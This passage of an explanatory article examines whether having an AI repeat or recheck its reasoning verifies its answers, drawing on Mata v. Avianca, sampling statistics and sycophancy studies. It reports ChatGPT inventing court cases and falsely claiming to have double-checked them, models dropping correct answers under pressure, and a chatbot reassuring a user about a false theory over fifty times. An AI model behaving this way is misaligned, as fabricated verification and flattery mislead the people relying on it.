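# Repeating an AI's reasoning as a check on its answers: what agreement between repeated outputs shows

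## What it means for an AI to repeat its reasoning

Repeating an AI's reasoning means having the same system go over a question it has already answered, to check the answer. Chatbot users do this when they type "are you sure?". Researchers do it by collecting dozens of answers to one question and counting how many match. Both hope that a later output will be evidence about the first. *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal-injury suit in a New York federal court, became a widely known example of how badly this check can fail.

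Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because Mata had filed it too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, looked for precedents for allowing the suit with ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of search engine. He typed requests such as "show me more cases", and Judge Castel wrote in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) that the chatbot "complied by making them up". Six of the decisions that Schwartz's side cited in court did not exist. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had the docket number of an unrelated case.

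Schwartz also asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case", and it said yes. When he asked for its source, it apologized and said that "upon double-checking" it had found that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two commercial legal databases, according to his court exhibit as reproduced by the legal-news site Mondaq. It gave a similar assurance when he asked whether the other cases were fake. A search of either database could not have found *Varghese*, so a real double-check would have led to the opposite answer.

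It is less clear when Schwartz asked. In an affidavit of May 25, 2023, he said the chatbot's assurance had misled him. Twelve days later he declared that he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the truth. Castel counted the shifting accounts as evidence of bad faith and imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on Schwartz, the colleague who had signed the papers, and their firm. The case is good evidence that a chatbot's check of itself can approve something entirely false, but because Schwartz's accounts conflict, it does little to show that the check deceived him. He had also made a better check himself by looking for the full text of *Varghese*, which he admitted at the hearing he could not find.

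### How a language model writes an answer

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that continues text. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. A token is a word, part of a word or a few digits. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred rounds. This process uses outside sources only if the developers have connected the model to a search engine or another tool.

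The fake *Varghese* opinion looks like what one would expect from such a process. Castel acknowledged that the invented decisions had some surface traits of real ones. But within a few pages, the opinion switches from a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese to a complaint by an Anish Varghese, whom an airline had kept off an overbooked flight.

Chance enters when the software picks the token. Suppose the text so far ends in "60 +" and the model gives "15" a probability of 0.6, "20" a probability of 0.3 and "25" the remaining 0.1. Before picking, the software adjusts these probabilities using a setting called temperature, written T. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5 they become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 they flatten to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19.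 At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, which researchers call greedy decoding.

A sample is one complete answer drawn in this way. Two samples may be identical until a single token differs, after which they can diverge permanently, because each later token depends on the ones before it. For example, if the model writes "20" after "60 +", it builds the rest of the answer on 20. Experimenters often choose a moderate temperature to get some variety while keeping the answers coherent. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) used a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model, and for three of its four models also limited each choice to the 40 most likely tokens.

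These probabilities measure how well a token continues the text, not the model's confidence that a statement is true. Wang and colleagues computed the average probability per token (a geometric mean) for whole worked solutions and found the values very close together. They concluded that the model could not distinguish well between right and wrong solutions. They tested models from 2022, but the difference between likely text and true text comes from the method itself and still exists.

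A model's context is the text it continues. In a chat, this normally includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, any attached documents and the model's own earlier replies. If a user repeats a question in the same chat, the context therefore includes the earlier answer. In a fresh session (a new conversation that carries nothing over), it does not.

Much of what a model writes before its answer also becomes part of the context. A chain of thought is written reasoning that precedes the final answer. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a car park that holds three cars when two more arrive. The model first writes that there are three cars, that two more come, and that 3 + 2 = 5. It then produces the final answer from text that already contains the sum, which helps a good deal on problems with several steps. However, every later line can also build on a mistake in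 an early one. A reasoning model is one trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, often out of the user's sight.

Two benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) supply much of the evidence on repeated answers. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, each with four options. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), it includes only questions that two independent experts answered correctly and most of the skilled non-experts got wrong. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a competition for school students whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Answers are more likely to match by chance on GPQA-Diamond, where two random guesses agree one time in four, than on AIME, where they agree one time in a thousand.

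### Five things people call repeating

"I had the AI check it again" can describe at least five procedures, which a simple example can help distinguish. A shop cuts the price of an £80 jacket by 25 per cent, and later raises the reduced price by 25 per cent. What does the jacket cost now? The cut takes off £20, leaving £60, and the rise adds a quarter of £60, which is £15, so the jacket now costs £75. Suppose the model's first answer was £80, with this working: 25 per cent of 80 is 20; 80 − 20 = 60; 60 + 20 = 80. The model mistakenly added the £20 from the cut instead of 25 per cent of £60.

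The user can have the model answer again in a fresh session by opening a new conversation and pasting in only the question. The context then contains neither the earlier answer of £80 nor the working behind it, so the model has to solve the problem from the start, and a different choice at the last step can lead to £75. If the model answers £80 again, the two attempts reached that answer separately, although the same model made both.

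When a user types "work it out again" under an AI's first answer, the model generates its new attempt from a text that already includes the old working, such as "60 + 20 = 80". That working may make the model more likely to repeat the same steps. The request may also make it more likely to change its answer, since people who ask for a second try have often found something wrong with the first. Whether the answer changes or stays the same, the user cannot easily tell if the result came from a recalculation or from these influences.

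A model can repeat its reasoning by retelling the steps it took. If asked how it got £80, it will probably write that the price fell by £20 to £60 and then rose by the same £20 to £80. This describes the earlier working accurately but requires no new arithmetic. A retelling can still help a human reader, who may notice that the second £20 should have been £15, but then the reader has caught the error, not the model.

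A user can also ask the AI to repeat a single step of its solution without showing it the original result. Suppose the solution raised £60 by 25 per cent and got £80. If the AI answers £75 when asked for that step again, the conflict shows that the mistake is there. Whether the check works depends on how the user divides the solution into steps. If the user asks only "what is 60 + 20?", the AI will correctly answer 80, and the check will miss the mistake, which was the choice to add 20.

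A user can ask the model for a verdict on its answer, such as whether £80 is right. The model may reply only "yes", which it can produce without any working. A reasoning model may first solve the problem again in its chain of thought, but the "yes" alone doesn't show whether it did.

Schwartz asked for a verdict on *Varghese*, but the reply, with its "upon double-checking", was worded as the report of a new search. Users can easily cause this kind of mismatch by accident, because a message such as "are you sure? go through it again" can produce a verdict, a retelling or a real second attempt. A user who wants a specific one of these has to set up the repeat so that the others can't be mistaken for it.

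### Repeatability and correctness

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high will show 72 every time a 70-kilo person steps on it, so its readings are perfectly repeatable but always wrong.

If the scale also varies at random, with a standard deviation of half a kilo, averaging 25 independent readings reduces that to a tenth of a kilo, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. Averaging leaves the two-kilo error unchanged. To find it, the owner has to put something of known weight on the scale. One test weight is enough to correct the scale for good, because it is wrong by the same amount for everyone. A language model is harder to correct because it can answer one question reliably and still get the next one wrong every time.

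If a model gives the jacket's correct price, £75, in 95% of samples and £80 in the rest, two independent samples agree with a probability of 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905. A worse model that gives £80 in 95% of samples and £75 in the rest has the same probability of agreement, so someone who saw only whether two answers matched could not tell the models apart. A mismatch does show that at least one of the answers is wrong, because the jacket has a single price.

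In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein objects to checking a source against itself. He describes a speaker who is unsure whether he has remembered a train's departure time correctly and checks it by recalling how the timetable page looked. Wittgenstein writes that justification "consists in appealing to something independent", and if nobody can test the mental picture of the timetable, it cannot confirm the memory. He compares the speaker to someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that its reports are true.

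The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* explains that Wittgenstein's image belongs to an argument about whether a person could give a word a meaning that only he could ever understand. The argument doesn't depend on doubts about the reliability of memory, though the image may suggest them. The problem in the private case is that there may never have been anything definite to remember. Most questions put to an AI do have definite answers. The jacket has a price, and *Varghese* either is or is not in the law reports. The image still applies to these questions because it shows a source being used to confirm itself. *Mata* contains an almost literal example, in which Castel noted that one of the invented decisions, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as precedent.

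Some repeats are closer than others to checking a news story against a second copy of the same newspaper. A retelling in the same conversation comes close, and so does a fresh session at temperature zero, at least in principle. A new sample drawn with some randomness may well correct a chance slip, but it will not correct an error in the information that both samples rely on.

A bookkeeper who adds a column downwards and then upwards, and gets the same total twice, has good reason to trust it more, even though one person did both additions. Careless slips fall in different places on different passes and seldom lead to the same wrong total. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that people gain confidence in an answer if several ways of thinking lead to it. They hypothesize that correct lines of reasoning agree on a final answer more often than faulty ones do. Their self-consistency method,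 which is based on this hypothesis, draws several samples and returns the most common answer.

The newspaper and the sum are both sound comparisons up to a point, but they rest on different assumptions about where errors come from. Redoing a sum catches slips that vary from one pass to the next, but not a mistake the bookkeeper makes on every pass. Someone who believes that seven eights are 54 will get the same wrong total going down the column and coming back up.

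## How much an agreeing repeat should raise confidence

Agreement between repeated outputs should raise confidence in an answer only to the extent that agreement is more likely when the answer is right than when it is wrong. For example, if a bookkeeper calculates a total twice and gets the same result, that rules out most careless slips, which are unlikely to recur in the same way. It doesn't rule out that the bookkeeper misremembers 7 × 8, because that mistake would produce the same wrong total both times.

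### Putting a number on agreement

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to use here in the form of odds. An answer with a 63% chance of being right has odds of 63 to 37, or about 1.7 to 1. When a repeat agrees with it:

odds after = odds before × (chance of agreement if the answer is right ÷ chance of agreement if it is wrong)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10 turns an even chance into odds of 10 to 1, or 91%. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were. If a chatbot says "yes" whenever it is asked whether a court case exists, even an invented one, its yes has a ratio of 1, and asking again doesn't help. Agreement from a model that gives one fixed answer to each question also has a ratio of 1, because the model repeats its answer whether it is right or wrong.

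The chance that two wrong answers match depends partly on how many wrong answers are possible. Suppose a model is right in 63% of samples, and its errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong option, so two wrong samples always match, and two samples that agree are right 74% of the time. With three wrong options, as on GPQA-Diamond, the figure is 90%. With ten it is 97%, and with 999, as on AIME, it is above 99.9%. If errors were concentrated on one wrong answer instead, all of these figures except the one for yes-or-no questions would be lower.

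People face a similar problem when they assess an adviser without ever learning the right answers. If a judge is right with probability a, an adviser is right with probability b, and their errors are independent, then they agree on two-option questions with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). A judge who is right 70% of the time will agree with a 90% adviser on 66% of questions and with a 60% adviser on 54%, so agreement helps identify the better adviser. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, had 46 volunteers guess which of two briefly flashed boxes held more dots and then hear a virtual adviser's opinion. Volunteers came to value the more accurate advisers even when nobody told them the correct answers. However, judging advisers by agreement overrates those who share the judge's errors, a problem the same paper explores in further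 experiments. An adviser who made exactly the same mistakes as the 70% judge would always agree and so seem perfect, despite being right only 70% of the time. The same problem affects repeated samples from one model, because they share at least some of their errors.

### Condorcet's jury

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 is a precise version of the idea that enough agreeing answers add up to near-certainty. It assumes that each juror votes for the correct verdict with the same probability p, which is above one half, and that the votes are independent given the truth. The chance that the majority is correct then approaches 1 as the jury grows. If p is 0.6, the majority is right 65% of the time with three jurors, 75% with eleven, and about 98% with 101.

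*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026), a report on an AI mathematics contest, says that majority voting over repeated attempts is the standard approach in competition mathematics and that it rests on this theorem. But the report adds that the same model with the same prompt makes the same systematic mistakes whatever the random seed (the number that determines the random choices in sampling). This breaks the theorem's second condition, that votes are independent given the truth. Under that condition, if the defendant is in fact guilty, one juror's mistaken vote doesn't make the next juror more likely to be mistaken.

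Votes in real juries are not independent either. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that jurors all see the same evidence, which can mislead even the best possible reader. Their 2002 draft gives the example of wind carrying an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. A thousand jurors who saw the hair would be no less likely to be misled by it than twelve.

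In their model, the jurors differ only in how they interpret the evidence, and their votes are independent once the evidence is fixed. Each juror is more likely than not to interpret it as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the chance that the majority matches the ideal interpretation approaches certainty, but the chance that the majority is correct approaches only the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

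### Independent samples with shared errors

Samples from a language model resemble these jurors. The question and the model's weights (the numbers set in training and used in every session) correspond to the jurors' evidence. At given settings, they determine the probability of each possible final answer. One sample has no effect on the next, but all are drawn from the same probabilities. Enough samples will show which answer the model gives most often, but they can't show whether that answer is right, because more samples only measure those probabilities more precisely.

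Whether samples from one model are independent depends on what is held fixed. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) examined 500 competition mathematics problems that a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, had attempted 256 times each in five separate sessions. After allowing for chance, a problem's success rate hardly changed between sessions. The correlation was about 0.0007, where 0 would mean complete independence. So for a given question, the samples were effectively independent. But they all answer the same question, so they are not independent for someone who does not know which questions the model tends to get wrong.

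In a simple example, each sample is right with probability 0.9 on 70% of questions. On the other 30%, each sample gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.9. All other answers are errors that never match each other. The user can't tell which kind of question is which.

Suppose a model's usual answer is right on 70% of questions, and each sample independently gives the usual answer 90% of the time and otherwise makes a stray error that no other sample repeats. A single sample is then right 63% of the time (0.7 × 0.9). Two samples agree only if both give the usual answer, which happens 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) whether that answer is right or wrong. The two samples therefore match and are right on 56.7% of questions (0.7 × 0.81), and match and are wrong on 24.3% (0.3 × 0.81), so 70% of agreeing pairs are right. Ten samples all agree only about 35% of the time, but that rate is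 also the same whether the usual answer is right or wrong. Ten agreeing samples are therefore still right 70% of the time, because agreement between two samples already rules out stray errors.

| Samples that all agree | Right in this example | Right if errors were independent and spread evenly over ten wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single answer) | 63% | 63% |
| 2 | 70% | 97% |
| 3 | 70% | 99.8% |
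| 10 | 70% | over 99.99% |

A second sample agrees with a right answer 90% of the time and with a wrong answer about 66% of the time, so the ratio in the evidence rule is 1.4. If errors were independent and evenly spread, the ratio would be 17. Someone who assumed independence would therefore treat two matching answers as nearly conclusive, when the match had raised the probability that the answer is right only from 63% to 70%.

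A mismatch is more informative than a match. In the example, if the second sample differs from the first, the chance that the first was right drops from 63% to 33%. The samples are also correlated because they answer the same question. A second sample is right 63% of the time overall, but 90% of the time when the first was right and only 17% when the first was wrong.

The flat 70% results from assuming that wrong answers are exactly as steady as right ones. If the fixed wrong answer comes up with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, with the rest as before, two agreeing samples are right 84% of the time and ten are right 99% of the time, because a wrong answer seldom comes up ten times in a row. If the wrong answer comes up with probability 0.95, two agreeing samples are right 68% of the time and ten only 58%, so agreement is slight evidence against the answer. We therefore need to know how steady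 a model's wrong answers are in practice. Experiments that repeat questions many times do find errors that return on nearly every sample.

### How many independent samples the repeats are worth

Statisticians summarize this kind of sharing with the intraclass correlation, written ρ (rho). It measures how strongly the correctness of two samples on the same question moves together, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are always both right or both wrong. Let θ be the model's success rate on one question, which varies from question to question, and let s be its average over all of them. Two samples on a question have only θ in common, so their covariance is the variance of θ, and

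ρ = Var(θ) ÷ [s(1 − s)]

In the example, θ is 0.9 on 70% of questions and 0 on the rest, so its mean, s, is 0.63. Its variance is 0.7 × 0.9² − 0.63², or 0.170. Dividing this by s(1 − s), which is 0.63 × 0.37, or 0.233, gives a ρ of about 0.73.

Now take n samples on one randomly chosen question and use the share that are right as an estimate of s. To get the variance of that share, add up n variances of s(1 − s) and n(n − 1) covariances of ρs(1 − s), and divide by n². The result is

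s(1 − s) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] ÷ n

With k fully independent samples the variance would be s(1 − s) ÷ k. The two are equal when

k = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

This k is the effective number of samples. As n grows it rises towards 1/ρ and never passes it. In the example, two samples are worth 1.16 independent ones, ten are worth 1.32, and a million are worth just under 1.37. (The likelihood ratio above was also 1.37, but only because the example uses 0.9 for both sorts of question.)

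Bay and Yearick take the formula from survey research, where Leslie Kish set it out in *Survey Sampling* (1965). Five people in one household resemble each other, so a pollster learns less from interviewing them than from interviewing one person in each of five households. An "independent sample" here likewise means one sample on a new question. In the example, a million attempts at one question give less information about the model's overall accuracy than single attempts at two different questions.

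Measured correlations are often this high. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open models to judge whether a given answer matched a reference answer, ten times per item at a temperature of 0.7. On the part of the test with equal numbers of matching and non-matching answers, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across models and prompts, so ten judgements gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. At the median correlation across all settings, treating the ten judgements as independent would make the standard error 2.7 times too small.

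Numerical estimates show shared error more directly, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to know exactly. They measured each error in powers of ten and split it into the model's average error on that question, which all its answers to the question share, and the remainder. The remainders of different answers were almost uncorrelated (correlations between −0.010 and +0.032, depending on the model), while the shared part made up about 91% of the variance in errors for the median model.

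Averaging answers reduces the error that varies between them but not the error they share. Thirty answers were equivalent to 1.10 independent ones, and averaging them cut the typical error by 1.7%. If the answers had also been unbiased on each question, averaging would have cut it by 74 to 79%. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this pattern explained only about a sixth of the shared error.

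In one exception, averaging gpt-oss-20b's answers in groups of thirty reduced its error by 21.7% on 15 questions about counting objects in containers. The shared part of the error was smaller on that set, so the formula predicts a larger gain. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested no models above 72 billion parameters and switched off the models' reasoning modes. A reasoning model could have more or less variation between its attempts, so their 91% figure should not be applied to one without a new measurement.

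### Choosing an answer has a different limit

The limit 1/ρ concerns the precision of an accuracy estimate, but most people who repeat a question want the right answer to it. Nitarach's report calculates that with ρ at 0.3, eight attempts reduce to 2.6 "effective votes". *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses the same formula for a panel of nine different models, whose errors overlap enough to leave about two votes. The term "effective votes" is easy to misread as meaning that a vote among eight samples is about as reliable as a vote among two or three independent ones, which the formula doesn't imply.

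Two hypothetical models show why. The first is right in 99% of samples on half of the questions and in 40% on the other half, and its errors are so scattered that no single wrong answer comes near 40%. Here ρ is 0.41, so samples on one question, however many, are worth at most 2.4 independent ones for estimating accuracy. But the right answer is the most common one on every question, so a vote among enough samples gets every question right. On each question, the second model gives the right answer in 30% of samples and one particular wrong answer in 60%. Its success rate is the same on every question, so ρ is 0 and the effective number of samples has no limit, but a vote among many samples gets every question wrong.

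A vote's accuracy is limited by the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. Bay and Yearick call this share the modal ceiling, after "mode", the statistical term for the most common value. In the worked example, the ceiling is 70%. Three samples, with ties broken at random, already give about 69% accuracy, and five give 70.0%, after which more samples bring no further gain.

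On questions where the most common answer is wrong, voting over more samples lowers accuracy. A single sample from the second invented model is right 30% of the time, whereas a large vote is almost never right. However, more samples also raise the chance that at least one is right, which reaches 97% with ten samples. Researchers call the share of questions with at least one right sample *coverage*. Higher coverage helps only if there is a way to recognize the right answer, such as a test that a computer program must pass.

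Bay and Yearick reanalysed sampling logs that other researchers had released to see how much these quantities differ in practice. In the table, GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH and MATH-500 contain harder competition problems. The first four rows use 10,000 samples per question and the last uses 256. The vote column is empty for MATH because their program could not read the answers in that log.

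| Test and model | One sample right | Most common answer right | At least one sample right | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 77% | 87% | 100% | 0.47 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 93% | 97% | 100% | 0.41 |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 27% | – | 98% | 0.48 |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 48% | – | 98% | 0.61 |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 27% | 45% | 88% | 0.40 |

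In the first four rows, ρ was between 0.41 and 0.61, so the 10,000 samples of each question were worth about two independent ones for estimating accuracy. For a benchmark score, spare computing time is therefore better used on more questions than on more samples of each. At a ρ of 0.5, a confidence interval that treats 256 samples of each question as independent is about eleven times too narrow.

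On MATH-500, choosing the most common answer among repeated samples raised accuracy from 27% to 45%, a large gain for a method that needs no answer key. The gain had levelled off by about 64 samples. On another 43% of the problems, at least one sample was correct but the correct answer was not the most common, so voting solved only about half of the problems for which a correct answer had been generated.

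When many wrong answers are possible, a vote can succeed without meeting Condorcet's requirement that each juror be right more than half the time, because the right answer only needs more votes than the most common wrong one. In the same log, the model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but the vote got 45% right. On many of the other problems, the errors were spread over different answers, so the right answer won with less than half of the votes.

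All of these models are small or old by late-2026 standards, and current ones do far better on the same problems. A better model's most common answer is right more often, which raises the highest accuracy that voting can reach. The remaining errors may then be mostly ones the model repeats from run to run, which voting can't remove. The logs cover only one family of models, so they aren't enough to tell whether this happens.

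### People who ask themselves twice

In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler studied the human version of this check by asking people to estimate the same quantity twice and averaging each person's two guesses. Averaging improved accuracy, but less than averaging guesses from two different people did. Averaging one person's guesses helped more when time had passed between them.

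A Dutch casino chain later provided much more data. During the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, visitors could guess the number of objects in a large transparent container for a prize of €100,000, and many guessed several times. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analysed all 1.2 million guesses. They estimated that the average of infinitely many guesses from one person would be as accurate as the average of guesses from 1.6 to 2.1 people. Part of this gain came from people's guesses improving over time. After removing that improvement, they estimated a range of 1.46 to 1.57 people.

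Van Dolder and van den Assem split each error into a bias that a person brings to every guess and noise that changes from guess to guess. They found that the bias had about twice the variance of the noise, so the correlation ρ between two guesses by one person is about two thirds, and the limit 1/ρ is about 1.5. Everyone also shared a third kind of error, which remains even when the whole crowd's guesses are averaged, and in 2015 that average was 86% too high.

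Waiting seemed to make second guesses more useful. When people entered two guesses at once, the correlation between them was above 0.8, and averaging them reduced the squared error by 16 to 18%. When more than five weeks passed between guesses, the reduction was about 30%. But people chose their own timing, so those who waited may have differed in other ways, and a preregistered replication of the earlier laboratory work found no benefit from delay. Waiting has no equivalent effect on a language model, because the weights of a given version don't change over time, whereas people forget their first guess and think of new considerations.

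Confidence is a separate question from accuracy, and the closest parallel for it is an experiment in Koriat's *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (2008). Forty-one students at the University of Haifa answered 105 two-option general-knowledge questions and rated their confidence in each answer, then did it all again after a short break. Koriat had deliberately included misleading questions. A clear majority chose the right answer on 35 questions and the wrong answer on 13, and the other 57 had no clear majority.

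Students repeated 83% of their first choices. They had been more confident in the answers they went on to repeat (72.5% on average) than in those they changed (56.4%), and this held for all three groups of questions. A student's confidence and accuracy were positively correlated (+0.47) on questions the majority got right, but negatively correlated (−0.24) on the 13 questions the majority got wrong. On those 13, students were surer of their wrong answers than of their right ones, and repeated the wrong ones more often. They were right 23% of the time, with an average confidence of 69%.

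The students' answers to the thirteen trick questions show what their confidence was tracking, but not how often this happens in ordinary life. Koriat states that the popular answer is correct for most questions. *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) proposes that people faced with a question call up a handful of considerations and feel confident to the extent that these favour the same option. Confidence is then roughly an estimate of how likely the person is to choose that option again. On most questions it is also a fair guide to being right, which may be why people still trust it on trick questions.

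## Making sure the repeat is a new attempt

The calculations so far treat a second answer as a new draw from the model. This is correct only if the model could not see its first answer, the settings allowed a different one, and the model actually ran again. In an ordinary chat, the model can still see its first answer. In an automated check, it is easy to miss that a setting rules out variation or that the script never called the model.

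### When the first answer stays in view

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested how seeing its first answer affects a model's second. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. Then they asked for a final answer, sometimes showing the first one and sometimes replacing it with "xx". The second prompt also included advice from an invented language model, along with that model's stated accuracy. The invented adviser agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or gave no answer.

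Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its choice 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was shown. When the adviser gave no answer, and so added no new information, Gemma never changed a first answer that was shown. A user would have got agreement every time, but it would have been no evidence that the answer was right. Gemma's confidence still rose. The probability it gave to its first choice was about right when that choice was hidden, and on average 21 percentage points too high when it was shown.

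Simple copying doesn't explain this. In an easier task, picking the even number from a pair, the experimenters replaced Gemma's answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, but changed its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time. The answer's attribution mattered more. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model, Gemma changed it about as often as when the answer was hidden (33.2% against 31.3%).

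Criticism had the opposite effect. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, contrary advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' theorem warrants, while supporting advice moved it by nearly the right amount. GPT-4o showed both tendencies too. Whether a model repeats its answer within the same conversation may therefore depend on whether anyone objected to it.

Those models are old by now, and they answered with a single letter. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found that newer models, such as Claude Opus 5, also tend to keep an answer they can see. Huang and Zhang replayed conversations in which a model had judged whether someone's conduct in a short story was wrong, and asked it to answer again. When the model could see its earlier answer, it changed that answer far less often than they calculated it would if it drew a new sample independently of the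 old one.

In one test, each model saw a verdict that it had reached in only a minority of its own samples, so a new sample would usually give a different one. When the models saw only the verdict, they changed it about half as often as new samples would have. When they also saw a written rationale, they changed it about 40% as often. A user who types "work it out again" under a full worked solution therefore probably gets a less independent attempt than under a bare answer. But most of the evidence comes from moral judgements, and the effect varied more between models on arithmetic questions.

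### Asking "Are you sure?"

Asking "Are you sure?" keeps the old answer in the conversation and hints that it may be wrong. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models from 2025 the same 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. After each first answer, they asked "Are you sure?" and, in a separate copy of the conversation, said "You are wrong!"

| Model | Right at first | Right after "Are you sure?" | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Right after "You are wrong!" |
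|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 72 | 6 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 9 | 10 | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 2 | 7 | 166 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 73 | 79 | 6 | 12 | 77 |

GPT-5.2 changed more than half of its right answers after a mild question but far fewer after a flat contradiction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern. The table shows that a result for one wording or model is a poor guide to the result for another.

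An answer that a model keeps when questioned isn't necessarily more likely to be right. GPT-5.2 was right both times on 61 questions and wrong both times on another 61. If it kept the same wrong answer on all of the second 61, the answers it kept were right 50% of the time, compared with 66.5% for its first answers. Some wrong answers may have changed to other wrong answers, which would raise the 50% figure. The same calculation for Gemini 3 Pro gives 87%, slightly above the 84.5% for its first answers.

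Saadat and Nemzer did not test simply repeating the question. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) did, using an older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. Over nine follow-ups on mathematics problems, "Think again" lowered the model's accuracy from 40.7% to 30.1% at the worst point, nearly as much as "You are wrong" did. "Are you sure?" lowered it by 5 points. Repeating the question nine times without these phrases changed accuracy by at most 2.8 points, so most of the drop came from the pressure rather than the repetition.

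Accuracy can also rise after a challenge without any real checking. GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy on a very hard benchmark started at about 10% and rose by about 2 points over the nine turns. He and colleagues point out that random switching can cause this, because a model that is nearly always wrong has few right answers to switch away from. Random switching usually lowers accuracy for models that start with more right answers. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two small models gave up right answers in 42% and 43% of challenges, and switched from a wrong answer to the right one in only 12.5% and 14%.

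Models can be even more likely to abandon a correct answer when the challenge includes an argument. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven leading models an argument for a wrong option after they had answered correctly, and they switched between 17.5% and 97.3% of the time, depending on the model. All seven switched more often when the prompt presented the argument as the model's own.

Some models recalculate when a user objects. Huang and Zhang asked models to track two counters through many rounds of a small program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out numerical working in 15% of its replies when nobody objected, and in 70 to 91% under four of the six civil objections they tried. Between 85 and 94% of the replies with working reached the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave way without written working, and when a user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, it abandoned right answers more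 readily than wrong ones. Written working is therefore better evidence of a new attempt than a changed answer is, except when a reasoning model rechecks the problem in a hidden chain of thought.

### Allan Brooks and his fifty reality checks

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from outside Toronto, came to believe during conversations with ChatGPT that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could break the encryption protecting global payments. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that he asked the chatbot for a reality check more than 50 times in three weeks, and that it reassured him every time.

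Brooks had also written to experts, and Michigan Public (2026) reports that their silence had begun to make him doubt the theory. He then described it to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". ChatGPT said the theory was false only after he had confronted it at length. Models also back down when they are right, so that reversal alone was weak evidence. Brooks later sued OpenAI (Milton, 2026, *Man vs. Machine*).

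Brooks switched to Gemini and started a new conversation at the same time, so the result doesn't show that Gemini had better judgement. To try to separate the two changes, the reporters gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from his exchanges with ChatGPT and asked for the next reply. Wherever they entered the conversation, both models responded much as ChatGPT had. This suggests that starting a new conversation mattered more than switching models. The reporters don't describe testing ChatGPT in a new conversation, which would have completed the comparison.

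Opening a new chat might not have given Brooks a new attempt. That February, ChatGPT had gained a memory feature that draws on earlier conversations and was on by default. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, said that "when you start a fresh chat, it's actually not fresh". Anyone who wants a fresh session has to turn memory off and remove any standing instructions that mention the earlier answer. Developers can avoid the problem by sending single requests with no history, as Huang and Zhang did.

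### Reviewing finished work in a fresh session

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether a fresh session helps a model find mistakes in longer work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean: ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Song planted five errors in each, 150 in all. One date function, for example, counted Saturdays as working days. The same model then reviewed each piece in four ways:

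- once in the session that had produced it;
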